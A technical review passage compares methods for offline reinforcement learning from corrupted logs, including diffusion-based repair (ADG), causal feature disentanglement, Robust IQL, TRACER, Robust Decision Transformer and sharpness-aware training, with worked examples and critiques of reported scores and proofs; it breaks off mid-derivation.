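where ι is the scale of the corruption. With ι = 1, the divergence is about 0.097 when ᾱ_k is 0.5 and 0.003 when ᾱ_k is 0.1. Since enough noise would hide any corruption of limited size, but would also hide the data, level 30 is a compromise. The theorem doesn't establish that the network will learn well from the noised data. Liu and colleagues assume that it will once the divergence is small enough.

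### Flagging and rebuilding records

ADG uses the trained network to detect corrupted records. The network receives a window of 11 consecutive records, five on each side of the one under test, without any added noise. If the central record is clean, the network should predict zero noise for it. ADG squares and sums the noise predicted for that record, rescales the totals across the dataset to between 0 and 1, and flags every record above 0.20. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, the expected signal grows with the square of the corruption scale and is strongest at the lowest noise level used in training, so ADG runs the detector at that level, which is 30.

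A second diffusion model, the denoiser, then trains in the usual way on the records that were not flagged. Some of the windows around these records include flagged ones, which the training loss ignores. To repair a flagged record, the denoiser processes the window centered on it and replaces only that record. Using a single network to both flag and repair records gave worse results, which Liu and colleagues attribute to interference between the two training losses.

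Liu and colleagues tested whether the neighbouring records supply the useful information by varying the number on each side from zero to seven on Walker2d. Detection and repair both improved considerably between zero and three records, then levelled off. IQL's scores after training on the repaired data followed the same pattern. Decision Transformer's scores changed less, probably because it already takes sequences as input.

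When only states are suspect, ADG's networks receive no actions. They learn which sequences of states are common in the log, which depends on the behaviour policy as well as the dynamics, P(s'|s,a). If the controller nearly always heats the house in the evening, ADG may treat a correct record of a room cooling at 7 p.m. as an error.

A correctly repaired state can also mislead a learner that copies actions. In the hand-warmed thermometer example, restoring the true temperature gives an accurate record of what happens when the controller turns the boiler down in a cool room. A learner that estimates values can use that record, but behaviour cloning will copy the controller's mistake.

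### Why deleting the false records is not enough

A simpler remedy is to delete whatever the detector flags. To find out how well this could work, Liu and colleagues trained five learners on four versions of the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d:

- the clean data;
- the same data with random noise in 30% of the states;
- the noisy data with every corrupted record removed;
- the noisy data after repair by ADG.

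The third version represents perfect filtering, which a real detector couldn't achieve. It still did not fully restore the learners' performance, and the shortfall was larger when they had only a tenth of the data. Repair was about as good as perfect filtering overall for CQL, IQL and RIQL, the robust version of IQL. It was much better for the two sequence models, Decision Transformer and its robust variant, which failed on the incomplete trajectories.

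Deleting the 30% of states that are corrupted removes 51% of transitions, because a transition is unusable if the state at either end is false. In the reduced HalfCheetah dataset, only about 9,800 of the 20,000 transitions would remain. The loss is even greater for long sequences, because the chance that 20 consecutive states are all intact is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. A large dataset may still contain similar transitions, but a small one may lose its only examples of some situations.

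In a further test with IQL and RIQL, Liu and colleagues used ADG's detector to choose which records to delete. Deleting them did not consistently help, and lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 to remove more suspect records did not improve the results. Repairing the data worked better than deleting records, even after the experimenters also deleted the false records the detector had missed.

Wei and colleagues also argue that filtering is wasteful. They mention a robot system that improved when its developers discarded the 80% of demonstrations that were not smooth enough. Adding jerky demonstrations improved their own method, and the robot's movements stayed smooth. The method uses poor demonstrations only at high or low noise levels, where they resemble the good ones. It starts with a dataset known to be good, whereas ADG has to identify the good records itself.

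### Scores after repair

The main tests cover 12 tasks. Six use the full and reduced datasets for the three simulated robots, three involve a robot arm in a kitchen, and three involve a robot hand with only 1% of the usual data. The table shows average normalized scores before and after repair, with 30% of records corrupted. "All fields" means that the state, action and reward were all corrupted in those records.

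| Learner | Random, states | Random, all fields | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

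Repairing the data raised every average score. With repaired data, ordinary IQL beat RIQL trained on corrupted data under all four kinds of corruption. Decision Transformer likewise beat its robust version under three of the four, but not when random noise affected all fields. Repair especially helped Decision Transformer on the reduced HalfCheetah dataset with random noise in the states, raising its score from 6.3 to 26.4. Individual results were less consistent, and on a hammering task with adversarially corrupted states, repair lowered the robust Decision Transformer's score from 116.6 to 93.4.

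Liu and colleagues describe the repaired scores as close to those on clean data, but this is doubtful for IQL on Walker2d. With random noise in the states, repair raised IQL's score from 17.5 to 27.9, while IQL scored 80.2 on clean data for the same task in the reward-poisoning tests by Xu, Gumaste and Singh. The two studies may have used different implementations, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

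ADG does not seem to depend on the exact type of noise. The theory assumes Gaussian corruption, and the main tests use uniform noise. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the states instead, repair raised IQL's average score over the six simulated-robot datasets from 20.5 to 29.7. ADG can also fill in missing actions. With 30% of the actions set to zero, repair raised a learner's score on HalfCheetah from 3.8 to 31.3, compared with 38.9 on clean data. On Hopper, it raised the score from 14.0 to 45.5, compared with 81.8 on clean data.

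ADG also takes little compute. Repairing the Walker2d dataset took 47 minutes on one graphics processor, while training IQL took nearly four hours. Liu and colleagues used the same threshold, window and noise level for every task, so the method may need less tuning than others. But they compared thresholds using the clean data and simulator scores, and someone with only a corrupted log would have neither.

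### Separating causal features from fragile ones

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Through Causal Feature Disentanglement* (2025) takes a different approach, called Robust Causal Feature Disentanglement (RCFD). An encoder splits each state into causal features c, which govern the dynamics, and non-causal features n, which are sensitive to corruption. For the heating system, c would include the room temperature and n might include the brightness of the thermostat's display. A fault that affected only the display reading would not change the actions of a policy that relied on c.

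The method rests on two main assumptions. The first is causal invariance, which means that setting n to any value leaves the expected reward and the distribution of next states unchanged:

P(s' | c, do(n)) = P(s' | c).

(The action is left out for brevity, and "do" means setting n by intervention.) The second is corruption locality, which means that corruption falls mainly on n. From these, the paper derives a limit on how far corruption can shift the distribution of the causal features:

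TV(clean c, corrupted c) ≤ δ · ε.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. ε is the intensity of the corruption, and δ is an attenuation factor between 0 and 1. The paper's bound on the policy's loss is also proportional to δ, so a small δ would make the policy much more robust.

The training loss has four parts:

- A behaviour cloning term trains the policy itself.
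- An alignment term compares features before and after the method adds noise to n. It adds this noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to 20% of the states in each batch. The text says that the term aligns causal features, but the printed formula compares non-causal ones.
- A contrastive term makes the representations of a state and its noisy copy similar to each other and different from those of other states.
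- A consistency term trains a graph network to reconstruct states, actions and rewards from one another over time.

The graph network also repairs the corrupted states. It learns which variables normally depend on one another, detects where those relationships fail to hold, and moves the suspect values towards its predictions. Like ADG, it uses the rest of the trajectory to correct a state.

Averaged over random corruption of states, actions and rewards, RCFD scored 58.6, about 16% more than the next-best method, Robust Decision Transformer. Under adversarial corruption it scored 54.6, about 16% more than RIQL. The results for random noise in the states alone are more relevant here, and they are mixed:

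| Task | RCFD | Strongest rival cited |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29.4 | 21.6 (RIQL) |
| Hopper | 84.3 | 65.6 (Robust Decision Transformer) |
| Walker2d | 44.7 | 53.1 (Robust Decision Transformer) |

According to the paper, the method does badly on Walker2d because it assumes that each variable directly affects only a few others, so it handles the dependencies between the robot's joints poorly. The paper also reports that the method is weak against adversarial changes to the states on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

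These scores can't be compared directly with ADG's because the RCFD paper describes corrupting separate transitions, while Liu and colleagues corrupt states in whole trajectories. The two papers also list different sizes for the HalfCheetah dataset (101,000 and 202,000 transitions).

### Whether corruption spares the causal features

Corruption locality is hard to reconcile with the paper's own tests. Like Xu and Chen and Liu and colleagues, the paper uses the standard random corruption, which adds noise to every dimension of a chosen state. That includes the joint angles and speeds, which make up most of the state in these tasks and largely determine how the robot moves next.

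The paper derives δ from the size of the noise in the causal features relative to the noise in the whole state. RCFD treats half of the features as causal, so if the noise were spread evenly between the two halves, δ would be √½, or about 0.71. The paper says δ is typically "much less than 1". The derivation also has a gap, because a small error does not always produce a small total variation distance. If a joint angle is almost constant in the clean data, even slight noise can move most of its readings outside their original range.

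An encoder might still reduce the noise because a walking robot's joints move together, which makes the readings partly redundant. Suppose a state has 17 readings but varies in only five independent directions. Discarding everything outside those directions would reduce evenly spread noise to √(5/17), or about 54%, of its original size, whether or not the remaining features were causal.

The paper's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. On Hopper, the average score fell by 28% without the mechanism that separates the features, by 15% without the training with added noise, and by 13.5% without the graph network's detection. All three parts seem useful, but this does not show that c contains the causes. The paper also reports mutual information of 0.23 between c and n, estimated from 100 pairs of states. A low value means that the two groups carry different information,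 but it does not show that one of them governs the dynamics.

The paper acknowledges some of these limits. It describes its bounds as "primarily … qualitative analytical tools" and notes that the distances in them cannot be reliably calculated for complex states, and that the benchmark has no known causal graph against which to check the features. A fairer test of the causal idea would add irrelevant variables to the state and corrupt only those. *Reward-Preserving Counterfactual State Editing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to this. It tests another causal method with injected spurious distractors and reports that the method was substantially more robust than standard learners.

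### A plausibility score for transitions

A model that scores whole transitions could also help find false states. *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models Are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a score for a method called MOREC. MOREC trains a network D to distinguish recorded transitions from ones generated by a model trained to fool it. The score is −ln(1 − D), so a transition with D = 0.9 scores 2.3 and one with D = 0.1 scores about 0.1.

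MOREC uses the score to choose among a world model's predictions and to stop a simulated run when the predictions become implausible. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the score correlated at −0.76 with the size of the model's errors. But D is trained to treat every recorded transition as genuine, so with a tampered log it would learn to accept the false ones too. To check a suspect log, one would first have to train D on data known to be clean.

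### When a long stretch is false

All these repairs depend on false records differing from the records around them. If the heating system's thermometer reads 2 °C too high for several days, each reading agrees with the ones around it, and the only obvious signs are the jumps at the start and end of the fault. ADG might even smooth those over by adjusting the readings at each jump to fit both the true temperatures on one side and the false ones on the other.

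The error still has a small effect on the logged dynamics. Suppose the house loses 2% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures every ten minutes. Because the room is 2 °C cooler than logged, it loses 0.04 °C less per step than the logged temperature would predict. With random variation of 0.2 °C per step, the average over the ten steps in an ADG window is uncertain by about 0.06 °C, which is too much to detect the discrepancy. Over 400 steps, or almost three days, the uncertainty falls to 0.01 °C and the discrepancy becomes detectable, but only if the owner knows the true rate of heat loss from other data.

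Slow errors are also difficult for ADG's training method. Wei and colleagues found that added noise hides rapid changes in robot movements before slow ones. Independent errors in single records are rapid changes, so moderate noise hides them. A gradual drift in the thermometer's readings would remain visible under much more noise, and the network could learn it as normal behaviour. The adversarial tests do not cover this case, because their attack alters one record at a time. An attacker trying to avoid detection could make each false state agree with its neighbours.

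Repair can also remove real but unusual events from the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ADG relies on consistency over time and may miss long-range dependencies, particularly where the dynamics change abruptly. If someone opens a window in January, the sudden drop in temperature looks like a sensor fault, and correcting it would remove one of the few records of how the house cools with a window open. A second thermometer could show whether the drop was real and reveal a steady error of 2 °C.

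## The case for treating every part of the record as suspect

The repairs described so far depend on knowing which part of a log to trust. Inferring actions from states and estimating rewards from next states both require the recorded states to be correct. But the owner of a suspect dataset seldom knows which fields are correct. Next states are numbers in a file, so anyone who can edit the rewards can probably edit the next states too. Some researchers therefore look for learning algorithms that tolerate outliers in any field, without needing to know which fields are corrupted.

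Yang and colleagues add the practical point that errors can arise when a machine stores, transmits, reads or processes data, and even after a program has loaded the data into memory. By then the program has usually split the trajectories into separate (s, a, r, s') records, so an error can damage one copy of a state but not the other. Checking the original file for mismatched copies would not reveal such an error.

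### How Robust IQL works

Yang and colleagues' Robust IQL (RIQL) keeps the overall structure of IQL and makes three changes.

The first is to put all the state variables on a common scale. RIQL subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation, calculating both over the s and s' columns together because either column may be corrupt. In the heating log, the time of day in minutes runs up to 1,440 while the room temperature varies by a few degrees, so without scaling the time could dominate the network's inputs. Earlier work had found that scaling made little difference with clean data, but it improved IQL in most of Yang and colleagues' tests with corrupted data.

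The second change replaces the squared error in IQL's Q-function training with the Huber loss. If x is the gap between the Bellman target and the current estimate, x = r + γV(s') − Q(s,a), the loss is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ.

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors smaller than δ and linear for larger ones. Suppose ten records describe the same state and action. Nine have a target of 8, and a false next state gives the tenth a target of −92. Squared error is smallest at the mean, which is (9 × 8 − 92)/10 = −2. With the Huber loss and δ = 1, the false record's gradient has a fixed magnitude of 1, while each true record's gradient has magnitude 8 − Q, where Q is the estimate. These gradients cancel when 9(8 − Q) = 1, so Q is about 7.89. If the false target were −9,200 instead, the mean would fall to about −913, but the Huber estimate would stay at 7.89.

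If the target of −92 in this calculation is genuine, because the action ends in disaster one time in ten, then −2 is the correct value and 7.89 is dangerously optimistic. The Huber loss cannot distinguish a false record from a rare event. The standard benchmarks seldom expose this problem because their simulated robots respond almost deterministically.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable δ, Huber regression recovers the correct Q-values for a given V as the dataset grows, even when the errors in the targets have infinite variance. The proof assumes those errors average to zero. An attacker who always makes good situations look bad violates that assumption, so the result applies better to sensor faults than to deliberate attacks.

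Their appendix says the loss approaches squared error as δ approaches 0, but under the formula a small δ gives something close to absolute error. Anyone reusing their recommended settings should check which version the code implements.

IQL usually makes its value estimates pessimistic by training two Q-functions and using the lower estimate, which can push values towards large negative numbers when next states are false. RIQL's third change is to train K Q-functions and use their α-quantile, a value near the low end of the sorted estimates. Suppose five functions estimate −60, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The minimum is −60, but with α = 0.25 the quantile is the second-lowest value, 5. With α = 0.1, it lies four tenths of the way from the lowest value to the second-lowest, at −34, so the result depends heavily on α.

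The Q-functions' estimates tend to differ more for corrupted records, so the quantile lowers the estimates for those records further. As a result, the value function V is more conservative for them, and the policy gives their actions less weight when it imitates the data.

### Where the square root comes from

Yang and colleagues' main theorem concerns ordinary IQL. It compares the policy IQL would learn from clean data with the one it learns from corrupted data. The difference in value is at most

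√(2M) · R_max/(1 − γ)² · (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the network's errors in imitating its target policy on the clean and corrupted data. The second term is the corruption bound given earlier, where ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of transitions.

The proof is based on how corruption changes the policy update. IQL imitates recorded actions with weights that are exponential in their advantage, so an error of ζᵢ in a record's Bellman target multiplies an action's weight by at most exp(ζᵢ) when β is 1. False states and actions change the recorded action probabilities by another factor, ζᵢ'. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum, so errors in states and actions enter ζ only through log ζᵢ'. These sums bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and corrupted target policies. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the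 difference in action probabilities using the square root of that divergence.

Because the corruption term in the bound grows with the square root of ζ, small amounts of corruption have a disproportionately large effect on it. If ζ is proportional to the number of false records, corrupting 1% of the data makes the term a tenth as large as corrupting all of it would. Reducing the share of false records from 30% to 3% shrinks the term by a factor of only about 3.2.

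The benefit of more data depends on how total corruption grows with the dataset. If a single incident damaged a fixed number of records, increasing the log from 10,000 transitions to a million would cut the corruption term to a tenth. If total corruption grew with the square root of the number of transitions, the same increase would cut the term to about a third. If a fixed share of records is false, total corruption grows in proportion to the dataset and the term does not shrink.

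The theorem gives only a limited guarantee against a real attack. It assumes that the learner already has the correct optimal value function, so it covers only the step that turns values into a policy. But false next states do much of their damage while IQL is learning the values. The bound also becomes infinite if a false record contains an action that the behaviour policy would never take in that state, because the ratio of the two action probabilities is then infinite.

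### RIQL's scores

The table shows average normalized scores on medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with 30% of transitions altered.

| False field | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
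| Overall | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

RIQL improves the average score whichever field is corrupted. Next states account for more than half of its overall gain under random corruption and nearly half under adversarial corruption. Some results vary widely between runs. With adversarially corrupted next states, the standard deviation across four runs was more than 20 points on both Walker2d and Hopper.

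RIQL also outperformed IQL outside this set of tests. On medium-expert data with random corruption, RIQL averaged 95.3 and IQL 81.5. On four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, with milder corruption, RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4, while behaviour cloning, Decision Transformer and EDAC all scored zero. RIQL takes only about 6% longer to train than IQL.

However, the three changes do not protect all fields equally. Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that scaling helped with every kind of corruption. The quantile mattered more for false states and actions, and the Huber loss mattered more for false rewards and next states. The best settings also depended on which field was corrupted. On Hopper with random corruption, they used δ = 0.1 for false states, and δ = 1.0 with α raised to 0.5 for false next states.

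Choosing settings by field undermines the argument for RIQL, since its appeal is that nobody needs to know which field is corrupted. A more relevant test corrupted all four fields on Hopper and Walker2d, altering a separate 20% of records in each field. A single combination (K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1) was at or near the best in both environments. A dataset owner with no information about the corruption could start with these settings, but might get worse results if only the next states were corrupted. For that case, Yang and colleagues recommend a higher α, such as 0.25, to avoid excessive pessimism.

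### Estimating uncertainty from every field

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* describes TRACER, a 2024 method designed to identify unreliable records by how uncertain their values are. TRACER replaces the single number Q(s,a) with a distribution over possible returns.

TRACER also trains three networks that each predict one recorded field from the others and the value distribution:

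- The action network uses the state, reward and next state.
- The reward network uses the state and action.
- The state network uses the action and reward.

One part of TRACER's loss makes each prediction match the recorded field. Another keeps the value distribution about the same when the prediction replaces that field. This ties each value estimate to several fields, any one of which may be false. The action network resembles an inverse dynamics model with extra inputs, so TRACER makes some use of the dynamics without assuming they are correct.

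TRACER then measures the entropy H of each record's value distribution, which is higher when the possible returns are more spread out. It multiplies the record's loss from the steps above by 1/exp(H). For a uniform distribution, exp(H) equals the width, so before normalization a record whose possible returns span 20 points would have a tenth of the weight of one whose returns span 2. The ordinary Bellman loss uses a version of the Huber loss instead of these weights.

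When only one field was corrupt, TRACER did slightly better than RIQL, averaging 61.1 to RIQL's 60.0 under random corruption and 58.1 to 56.2 under adversarial corruption. Its lead was larger when all four fields were corrupt, with an average of 24.5 to RIQL's 20.3. But both scores are low. Behaviour cloning averaged 16.0 in the same tests, and RIQL did worse than ordinary IQL on Hopper with random corruption and on Walker2d with adversarial corruption. Evidently, a method that tolerates errors in any one field does not necessarily tolerate errors in all of them together.

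To check whether entropy identifies corrupted records, the experimenters drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The count rose unevenly during training. However, averages over 32 records are much easier to separate than individual records. If corrupted records had entropy 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the corrupted half would have the higher average in about 88% of batches, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one about 58% of the time. The weights apply to individual records, so the test probably overstates how well they work.

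High entropy can also come from randomness in the environment. At the delivery robot's junction, turning left leads to the dock 80% of the time and to the ditch otherwise. An uncorrupted record of that turn has a wide range of possible returns, so TRACER could give it less weight than a record of a predictable but unimportant move.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues avoid value functions. Their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) builds on Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a stretch of the trajectory, 20 steps long in their tests. If one state is false, the surrounding steps still carry useful information. RDT also predicts rewards, which gives the network a second training signal when actions are false. It adds three protections as well.

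Embedding dropout deals with false inputs. The network first converts each state, action and return-to-go into an embedding, a list of internal features. During training, RDT randomly sets some of these features to zero, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dropping whole states worked less well, which Xu and colleagues attribute to corrupted trajectories having less redundant information.

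The Gaussian-weighted loss deals with false labels, meaning the actions and rewards that the network learns to predict. If the prediction error for a label is e, its weight is

w = exp(−βe²).

With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02. This works because a network usually learns the common patterns in its data before it memorizes exceptions, so false labels tend to have larger errors. Rare but correct actions can have large errors too, so in a driving log with only a few turns, this loss could give the turns very little weight.

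Iterative correction changes the dataset itself. RDT tracks the running average and spread of its prediction errors. When an action's error is far above the average, it permanently replaces the recorded action with its own prediction. It does the same for rewards and then recalculates the returns-to-go. In a test with false actions, the average squared difference between the corrected actions and the true ones fell to near zero.

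Unlike the inverse dynamics repairs described earlier, RDT predicts an action from the steps before it and ignores the next state. Suppose robots nearly always turn left at the junction, but one turns right and ends up on the right-hand road. An inverse model could use the robot's new position to confirm the unusual turn, but RDT might change the label to "left". RDT corrects actions and rewards but not states, because Xu and colleagues were concerned that predicting the many variables in a state would harm the policy.

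### Results with little data

Sequence models have their clearest advantage when data are scarce. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the trajectories for the three simulated robots and 1% for tasks with a robot hand. They used the full kitchen-task datasets, which were already small. They then corrupted the states, actions or rewards at a rate of 30%.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
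|---|---|---|
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| RIQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| CQL | 3.8 | 3.0 |

RDT had the highest score in 24 of the 27 random tests. Its largest advantage came with adversarial actions, where it averaged 45.3, compared with 22.1 for Decision Transformer.

With full datasets, the ranking reverses and RIQL outscores Decision Transformer. Yang and colleagues report averages of 60.0 for RIQL and 46.0 for Decision Transformer under random corruption, and 56.2 and 42.7 under adversarial corruption. The two studies use different sets of tasks, but both include HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On those three, when states, actions or rewards are randomly corrupted, RIQL scores 60.9 and Decision Transformer 44.2 with all the data, compared with 13.7 and 21.2 with a tenth of it.

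Storage format explains only part of this reversal. Xu and colleagues store each state once, so a false state affects two transitions and harms RIQL more than in Yang and colleagues' tests. But RIQL also trails Decision Transformer when only the rewards are false, by 18.6 to 24.2, and storage format makes no difference there. The reversal more likely occurs because a small dataset has few similar records to offset a false one, and RIQL needs them to estimate values before it can choose actions.

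Part of RDT's advantage may also come from its network architecture. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same kind of network as RDT, RIQL performed substantially better overall, especially on the robot-hand tasks, but it still did not match RDT.

### Flatter solutions

More recent work adds protection to existing methods. In November 2025, Xu and Chen proposed changing how IQL and RIQL adjust their network weights. They suggest that corrupted data lead training towards sharp minima, where a small change in the weights causes a large rise in the loss. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flatter regions in two steps:

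1. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest.
2. It calculates the gradient at that worse point and uses it to update the original weights.

In an early test on HalfCheetah, this helped most when Xu and Chen applied it only to the value function V. Their main tests corrupted either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. The averages over the usual three robots were:

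| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

RIQL's score fell in 4 of its 12 tests, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. On Hopper with adversarial corruption of all three fields, the score dropped from 60.4 to 49.8. Hopper also accounts for nearly four fifths of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption, and one of those two results has a standard deviation of 28 points across three runs. The best ρ ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the robot, the algorithm and the type of attack, and an owner would have to choose ρ without knowing the type of attack.

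The evidence that corrupted data leads to sharp solutions is weaker than the evidence that SAM helps. Xu and Chen plot how the reward changes around two IQL solutions, both trained on corrupted data, and the surface is smoother around the one trained with SAM. They would also need to plot a solution trained on clean data to show that corruption caused the sharpness.

### When the learner goes online

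Corruption can continue in new records even after the policy can act and test suspicious ones. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* studies this situation. A policy first trains on a dataset with 30% of its records altered, then interacts with an uncorrupted environment, but its new experience is corrupted in storage with a probability of 50%.

Under these conditions, RIQL's average score fell from 58.4 after offline training to 54.9. On Hopper with false states, its score fell from 78.3 to 29.2.

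The paper attributes this partly to the policy's heavy tails, which put too much probability on extreme actions. In the paper's measurements, RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though the Huber loss makes RIQL's value estimates less sensitive to extreme targets. Heavy tails matter little in offline tests, where the policy takes its most probable action, but they matter more online, where it has to sample actions to explore.

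The proposed remedy, called RPEX, keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a second one beside it. Each policy suggests an action, and the learner usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX adjusts this choice by adding a multiple of

(Q − V)/π(a|s), limited to between −10,000 and 100,

to each action's selection weight, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to its suggestion. An action that is worse than average by 2 has an adjustment of −4 if its probability is 50%, and −200 if its probability is 1%. The learner therefore avoids actions that are both poor and improbable, which are likely products of corruption. (As printed, the formula can produce negative probabilities, so a working version needs a further limit.)

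RPEX raised the average from 58.4 to 75.2, while the same two-policy arrangement without the adjustment reached 66.6. False states remained difficult for RPEX, which finished at 73.1 on Hopper, well above the other RIQL-based methods but below its starting score of 78.3.

### What RobustRLlib compares

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark published in October 2026, combines 17 robust reinforcement learning algorithms in one library and tests them under 273 kinds of disturbance. Nearly all of the disturbances occur after training, such as changes in gravity, sensor noise or delayed actions. The offline methods learn from standard datasets. One set of tests adds noise to the rewards or delays them during learning, but no tests corrupt the states, actions or next states used for learning. The library also leaves out RIQL, TRACER and RDT, so it does not compare all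 the methods discussed here.

Chen and colleagues chose RORL as their strongest robust offline method for tests that combined several disturbances, but its results there can't replace tests with corrupted data. RORL is designed to handle perturbed observations, and it trains a policy to act consistently when observations vary slightly. But when Xu and colleagues trained RORL on corrupted data and then perturbed its observations, it failed, while RDT stayed stable.

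Chen and colleagues also found that methods did not reliably perform best under the disturbance they were designed for. If the same is true of corrupted data, a method presented as robust to false rewards or false next states also needs to be tested with the other fields corrupted.

### The cost of equal suspicion

People who trust the dynamics would reply that suspecting every part of the record equally wastes information when someone has altered only the labels. In the junction example where an attacker sets 60 of the Left rewards to 0, the Left records have 20 rewards of 1 and 80 of 0, while the Right records have 30 of 1 and 70 of 0. No setting of the Huber loss can rank Left above Right, because most of the false rewards match genuine zeros. A learner that relies on the arrival counts can still recover the correct ranking.

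RIQL can't distinguish a false reward from a false next state because its Bellman target adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state. Either one can produce an unusually low target, and the Huber loss depends only on the total. RIQL can therefore work without knowing which field is false, but it can't keep the accurate part of a corrupted record.

Giving less weight to whole records can introduce its own bias. If a method identified all 60 altered records and ignored them, 20 arrivals at the dock and 20 in the ditch would remain, so Left would seem to succeed half the time instead of 80%. With 72 altered records, Left would look slightly worse than Right, as it did after the selective deletion described earlier. Discarding only the suspect rewards would leave the arrival counts intact.

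The loss is smaller when errors are random. Ignoring a random 30% of records increases the standard error of an estimated probability by about 20% but introduces no bias. With a million transitions, this increase may hardly matter. The objection is therefore strongest when data are scarce or when false labels are concentrated on particular outcomes, as a deliberate attacker would probably arrange.

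This objection applies only if the owner has some reason to believe that only the labels are false. If the arrivals are false too, a learner that relies on them will send the robot the wrong way. Guarding against other kinds of corruption also does not appear to hurt RIQL when only rewards are corrupt, since it scores 70.5 under random corruption and IQL scores 59.1. But IQL does not use the dynamics to repair rewards, so this result does not show how RIQL would compare with a method that does.

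None of the papers on RIQL, TRACER, RDT, sharpness-aware training or RPEX makes that comparison. Their baselines are mostly general offline learners or other methods designed to tolerate outliers. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a diffusion-based method to repair corrupted data. Ordinary IQL trained on the repaired data beat RIQL trained on the corrupted data. The repair also improved RIQL, so a data owner can combine the two approaches. But the repair does not rely on the dynamics alone, so the result is not a clean test of trusting them.

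A direct test would compare methods that trust the dynamics with methods that treat every part of the record as suspect. Both would train on three versions of the same log, one with false rewards, one with false actions and one with false next states, without any indication of which was which. A method that trusts the dynamics should do best on the first two, and the third would show how much that trust can hurt performance.

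## The case for guarantees that hold whatever was changed

Experiments with corrupted data show how well a method handles the corruption the experimenters chose, but an attacker can choose a different kind. Some researchers therefore want a defence to have a proved limit on the harm. The limit should depend on how much of the data someone altered, but not on which fields or how. It would then cover false next states as well as false rewards, and the owner of a dataset would not have to decide whether to trust the recorded dynamics.

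### Contamination and linear environments

Most of the proofs assume ε-contamination, in which an attacker who has seen the whole dataset can rewrite up to a fraction ε of it. The attacker can invent a state, action, reward and next state that fit together perfectly, or use values that no sensor could produce.

The proofs also need some structure in the environment. Theorists call an environment with states, actions, rewards and dynamics a Markov decision process, or MDP. In a linear MDP, a list of d known numbers, φ(s,a), describes each state-action pair. The average reward and the dynamics are

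R(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s'),

where the learner does not know θ or μ. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

The simplest example is a table. A heating system with ten temperature bands and a boiler that is either on or off has 20 state-action pairs. If φ has 20 entries, with a 1 for the current pair and 0 elsewhere, any rewards and dynamics fit the formulas, and d is 20. With other features, the learner can apply what it learns about one pair to similar ones. Either way, Q(s,a) is also linear in φ, so d numbers are enough to describe it at each step. Tasks in this literature usually last a fixed number of steps, H, and returns are undiscounted sums of rewards.

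### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under ε-contamination, any algorithm's policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order Hdε in the worst case. The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on one state-action pair. Suppose there are 20 pairs (d = 20) and the attacker can alter 1% of all records (ε = 1%). The rarest pair accounts for at most 5% of the records, so an attacker who targets only that pair can alter at least 20% of its records.

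To turn this into a loss, the proof compares two environments with the same dynamics. With these numbers, they differ as follows:

- In the first environment, one pair gives a reward of 1 a tenth of the time, and all the others give nothing.
- In the second, that pair gives the same reward, but the rarest pair in the data also gives a reward of 1 a fifth of the time.

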